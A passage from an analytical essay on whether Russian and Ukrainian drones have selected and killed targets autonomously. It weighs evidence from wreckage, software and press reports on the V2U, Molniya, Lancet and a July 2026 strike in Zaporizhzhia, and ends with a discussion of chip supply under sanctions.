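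### Russia's intentions and the test near Bakhmut

Russia has remained unwilling to accept new rules at the United Nations. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (August 2026), Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, wrote that Russia, China and the United States are the main military powers that tend to resist binding limits on autonomous weapons, because they want to preserve their flexibility and military edge. By then, years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced no binding rules, and the treaty's next review conference was due in November.

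This fits Allen's description of Russia as an obstructionist, but it doesn't help much in predicting what Russia will do on the battlefield. The United States also resists binding rules, and a government may oppose a treaty only to keep its options open. A government that supports limits may also test the weapons. Ukraine has backed UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force, and its own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Yet in June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that his country's drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the decision.

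Kokhanovskyy was speaking to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports him as saying that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". They had no video link and were to search for targets and attack whatever they found. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the death toll at two and describes the mission as a one-off test.

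The account comes from one man, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Nobody watched the attack, so the deaths were inferred from what the pilots saw afterwards, and other weapons on that front could have killed the same soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the matter, since he is developing a battery of 64 largely autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. But he volunteered the story at a Ukrainian government event, even though it does not fit easily with the government's official position, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

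If he is right, Ukraine deliberately used a lethal autonomous weapon about a year before the reports of the Russian drone that flew in groups. Allen had expected jamming to affect both sides, but he discussed the temptation to delegate killing to machines as a Russian problem and linked it to Russia's contempt for civilian life. Ukraine also had strong motives, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and CSIS found that its commanders broadly agreed that machines should replace people in direct combat. The test suggests that jamming and a shortage of troops can push an army towards autonomous weapons even when its government officially rejects them.

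The order of events is still uncertain because the known dates depend on when someone chose to talk or recovered a wreck. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) dates the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting to 6 July 2026, about two years after the Ukrainian test. Ukraine's test stayed out of the news for most of that time, and an early Russian test could also have gone unreported.

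## What wreckage shows about later Russian drones

A recovered drone can show whether a pilot could have been flying it when it attacked, which footage rarely does. A pilot needs a link to see where the drone is going and send it commands, so a drone with no antenna, modem or fibre-optic cable must have flown the last stretch alone. A person may still have chosen the target by entering its coordinates before launch.

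An onboard computer can run image recognition, but it can also compare the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain to work out where the drone is, or keep a lock on a target that an operator has picked. Investigators found a Jetson module, the small Nvidia computer already known from the Lancet-3, in a ZALA 421-16E, a reconnaissance drone with no warhead. In her 2026 CSIS study, Bondar warns that such components do not by themselves confirm autonomy. Software is better evidence if investigators can read it, since it may show which objects the developers trained the drone to find.

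Most of the published findings come from Ukrainian officials, who want tighter sanctions on Russia and so have a reason to stress the danger. But Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, also found AI-enhanced features in downed Russian drones, according to a New York Times report excerpted in the AI Incident Database.

### The V2U

The V2U is a loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Russia first used it in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to EurAsian Times. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone compares live video with a terrain map stored on board.

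Bondar reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Nobody could therefore have steered the later drones or approved their attacks in flight.

The V2U carries a Jetson Orin, a recent model of the Nvidia computer, and reportedly runs a neural network called YOLOv5. Bondar writes that this lets the drone recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity from contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". The description is puzzling because YOLOv5 is designed to assign each object it detects to a class. A drone that couldn't classify objects could still pick something to attack, but it would be very unlikely to tell an army lorry from a bus.

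Bondar, in a study for the CSIS centre where Allen was founding director, concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat. "Likely" seems about right, because the missing modems are strong evidence that no pilot was involved by late 2025, but a drone without a modem could still have flown to preset coordinates and used its computer only to navigate. To rule that out, Bondar relies on the recognition software and on reports of how V2Us behaved in flight. A month earlier, Euromaidan Press' *GUR* had called the V2U "semi-autonomous" in passing and described fully autonomous weapons as still out of reach.

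According to the most striking of those reports, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked together. If they did this on their own, they were autonomous weapons by any of the definitions discussed so far. But the attack came months before the first known V2Us without modems, and EurAsian Times reports that early V2Us could either fly autonomously or be piloted over LTE. Someone watching the video could therefore have seen the vehicles and redirected the drones. The same doubt applies to Ukrainian reports from that spring, probably about the V2U, of drones that struck in groups without an operator's approval.

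It is also unclear how the drones coordinated. Bondar suggests that they used their cameras to recognise markings painted on one another's wings, and flew at different heights to stay in view. This would let a group scatter and regroup after losing a member without sending radio signals. She calls this an inference and says it cannot be confirmed with certainty. The markings might only have helped ground crews tell the drones apart, and the earlier V2Us could have used their modems to coordinate.

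### Shahed-type drones and the Lancet over Kyiv

Other wrecks contained similar computers alongside equipment for a human pilot. On 19 June 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military electronics expert known as "Flash", published photographs of a downed Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. Litnarovych (2025), in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*, listed a camera, a Jetson Orin computer and a direct radio control system, through which a person could have chosen the target.

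Ukrainian Major General Klochkov made a stronger claim about the MS001, a Shahed variant, saying that it identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Yet his list of its parts included a radio modem for telemetry and communication within a swarm. The parts are consistent with his claim but don't establish it.

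Since then, Russia has also worked harder to keep its long-range drones connected. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described cameras on long-range Russian attack drones and precision strikes on Kyiv using mesh networks, in which drones relay radio signals to one another. A camera in the wreck of a long-range drone is therefore poor evidence that the drone chose its own targets.

In March 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Lancet, the drone Allen had singled out, over Kyiv. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) reported on 23 March that the drone contained an AI module based on the Nvidia Jetson. But HUR said pilots still had to steer it in real time, and that the Russians were only "trying to introduce elements of autonomous guidance", as quoted by Euromaidan Press. The claim that the Lancet still needed a pilot is fairly credible, because HUR had little reason to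 play down the autonomy of a Russian weapon.

### The Molniya

Volunteers built the first Molniya drones from foam and plywood for about $300 each, and the Russian state later paid for mass production. A Lancet costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets.

According to Bondar, every mass-produced model uses basic AI for terminal guidance. The operator chooses a target on the video feed and locks onto it. Software then follows the object by its contrast and movement, and keeps steering if jamming cuts the link. It does not identify the object as a tank or a tractor. By Bondar's account, the standard Molniya is therefore an AI-enabled weapon but not an autonomous one, because a person selects the target. The Institute for the Study of War applied a stricter standard in June 2025, saying that machine-vision drones were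 not "fully AI-enabled" because they could not distinguish targets independently. The launch figures show how common automatic target-following has become, but they do not measure how many Russian drones select their own targets.

A different version appeared over the southern city of Zaporizhzhia in the summer of 2026. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July that Russia had begun deploying autonomous Molniyas there in large numbers, and included a photograph from Beskrestnov. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the first confirmed interception six days later. The drone had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said it also had a circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the top cover.

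"Mass use" was probably an exaggeration. Euromaidan Press reported that Russia launched no more than ten Molniyas of all kinds a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction, and Ukrainian officials later described the autonomous ones as tests. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* described their abilities more cautiously, saying Ukraine believed navigation and targeting "may now run without humans". Beskrestnov also said Russia was testing a Molniya controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Such a drone would need no control antenna but would still have a pilot, so investigators who find no antenna also have to check for a cable.

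### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July a Molniya drone flying towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men aged 41 and 48. That August, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian drone experts, military commanders and a forensic team had examined debris from this strike and others in the city. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and that near the station it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

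The examiners first suspected autonomy because the drones had Nvidia modules and no antennas. The drone that killed the three people also flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation. An explosion can destroy an antenna, but radio silence across the whole group is hard to explain if pilots were watching live video by radio.

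The software was the most direct evidence. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the Nvidia module was not encrypted. They found terrain images that the drone used to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of objects it was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute said developers had trained the drone in virtual reality. If so, they could have produced at least some of the training data without filming real gas stations, which would ease the shortage of images that Allen described.

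Outsiders could check only part of this. The officials showed Times reporters debris from two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Meduza noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article. The reporters photographed the modules, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. Nvidia could not identify the software or the fatal drone that way, so readers have to trust the Ukrainian examiners for the crucial claim about the code.

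Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code is surely better proof, if the officials described it correctly, because Russia had also put the same kind of computer in the Shahed that had a radio control system, and Bondar's own study cautions against inferring autonomy from parts.

### Did the drone select its target?

Russian personnel chose the gas station, and the drone then looked for a propane tank there. Whether this meets the Pentagon's "select and engage" test depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, the drone only chose where to hit it, much as the upgraded Lancet reportedly aims at a weak point on a vehicle its operator chose. The drone might also count as semi-autonomous under the rule for munitions that lock on after launch, if training it to recognize propane tanks and sending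 it to a station known to have them was enough to limit it to the intended targets. Kushnikov's description of the drone as "a preprogrammed tool" fits this reading.

But if the target was the tank, no person had selected it. The code reportedly described types of objects, and under the 2023 directive, choosing a general class of targets does not count as human selection. Choosing a destination isn't enough either, since crews also decide where to send the Harpy, which is still an autonomous weapon.

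Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon may depend on a detail of its software. If it could attack only within the station, it was close to an ordinary guided weapon that refines its aim. If it would also have attacked a similar tank in a yard down the road, its programmers had chosen only a type of target, and it was an autonomous weapon. The published findings do not show which was the case. The V2U attack of May 2025 would be a much clearer example of a machine selecting its own target if it happened as described, but the evidence for it is weaker.

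The Insider wrote that the drone failed to get around a building near the station, so a navigation failure seems to have been the immediate cause of the deaths. There is no sign that the drone selected the three people as targets. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same building, but a pilot with a working video link might have avoided it, or seen the people and broken off the attack.

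It is also less certain than headlines suggested that the strike was the first of its kind. Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported more broadly that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. However, Bondar's April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from Russia's use of the V2U, and Ukraine's reported test near Bakhmut would have killed Russian soldiers two years before the strike. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) wrote only that the strike "may be" the first case of Russia using a drone whose onboard AI made all the targeting decisions.

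Meduza's account of the investigation includes no Russian comment on the strike. Rostec had offered the Molniya for export under the name Lightning 13 at an exhibition in Belarus in June, a few weeks before the strike.

Later reports suggest that the experiments have continued. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. "Autonomous guidance" can refer simply to navigation without satellites, so the report does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Kryzhanivska also reported analysts' warnings that Russia was using daytime raids by jet-powered drones to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If the analysts are right, Russia is now collecting the operational data that Allen thought it lacked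 in 2022.

### Chips

In 2022 Allen listed the "major shortages" of chips caused by sanctions as an obstacle to advanced AI in Russia. Four years later, Bondar searched HUR's database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons and counted 705 components relevant to AI in recovered drones: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies based in the United States made more than half of them, including about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory units. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent.

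The count shows that sanctions did not keep Western electronics out of Russian drones. It is weaker evidence of AI use than the total suggests, because Bondar included every processor that could in theory support AI functions, and many of these may have handled routine tasks such as stabilising the aircraft. The count also doesn't measure supply, since hundreds of different parts could have turned up in the wreckage even if Russia had far fewer chips than it wanted.

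The Jetson modules are better evidence against Allen's premise. Nvidia told Kramer that it does not sell them in Russia but that resellers offer them widely. Each costs a few hundred dollars. Developers of AI-assisted weapons told Euromaidan Press that Nvidia boards are expensive for expendable drones, and a single board could easily double the price of a basic $300 Molniya. Cost may therefore limit the use of AI in cheap drones more than sanctions do.

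Russia still seems to be short of large-scale computing power. Its national AI strategy aims to raise domestic capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop by 2030, and Bondar describes a country that adapts foreign AI models because it cannot compete in building the most advanced ones. Allen was probably right about the most advanced models. But a drone needs only a small network that can recognise a few kinds of objects, and an onboard computer that is small and uses little power. The shortage Allen described was therefore a much weaker barrier to machine learning in weapons than he supposed.
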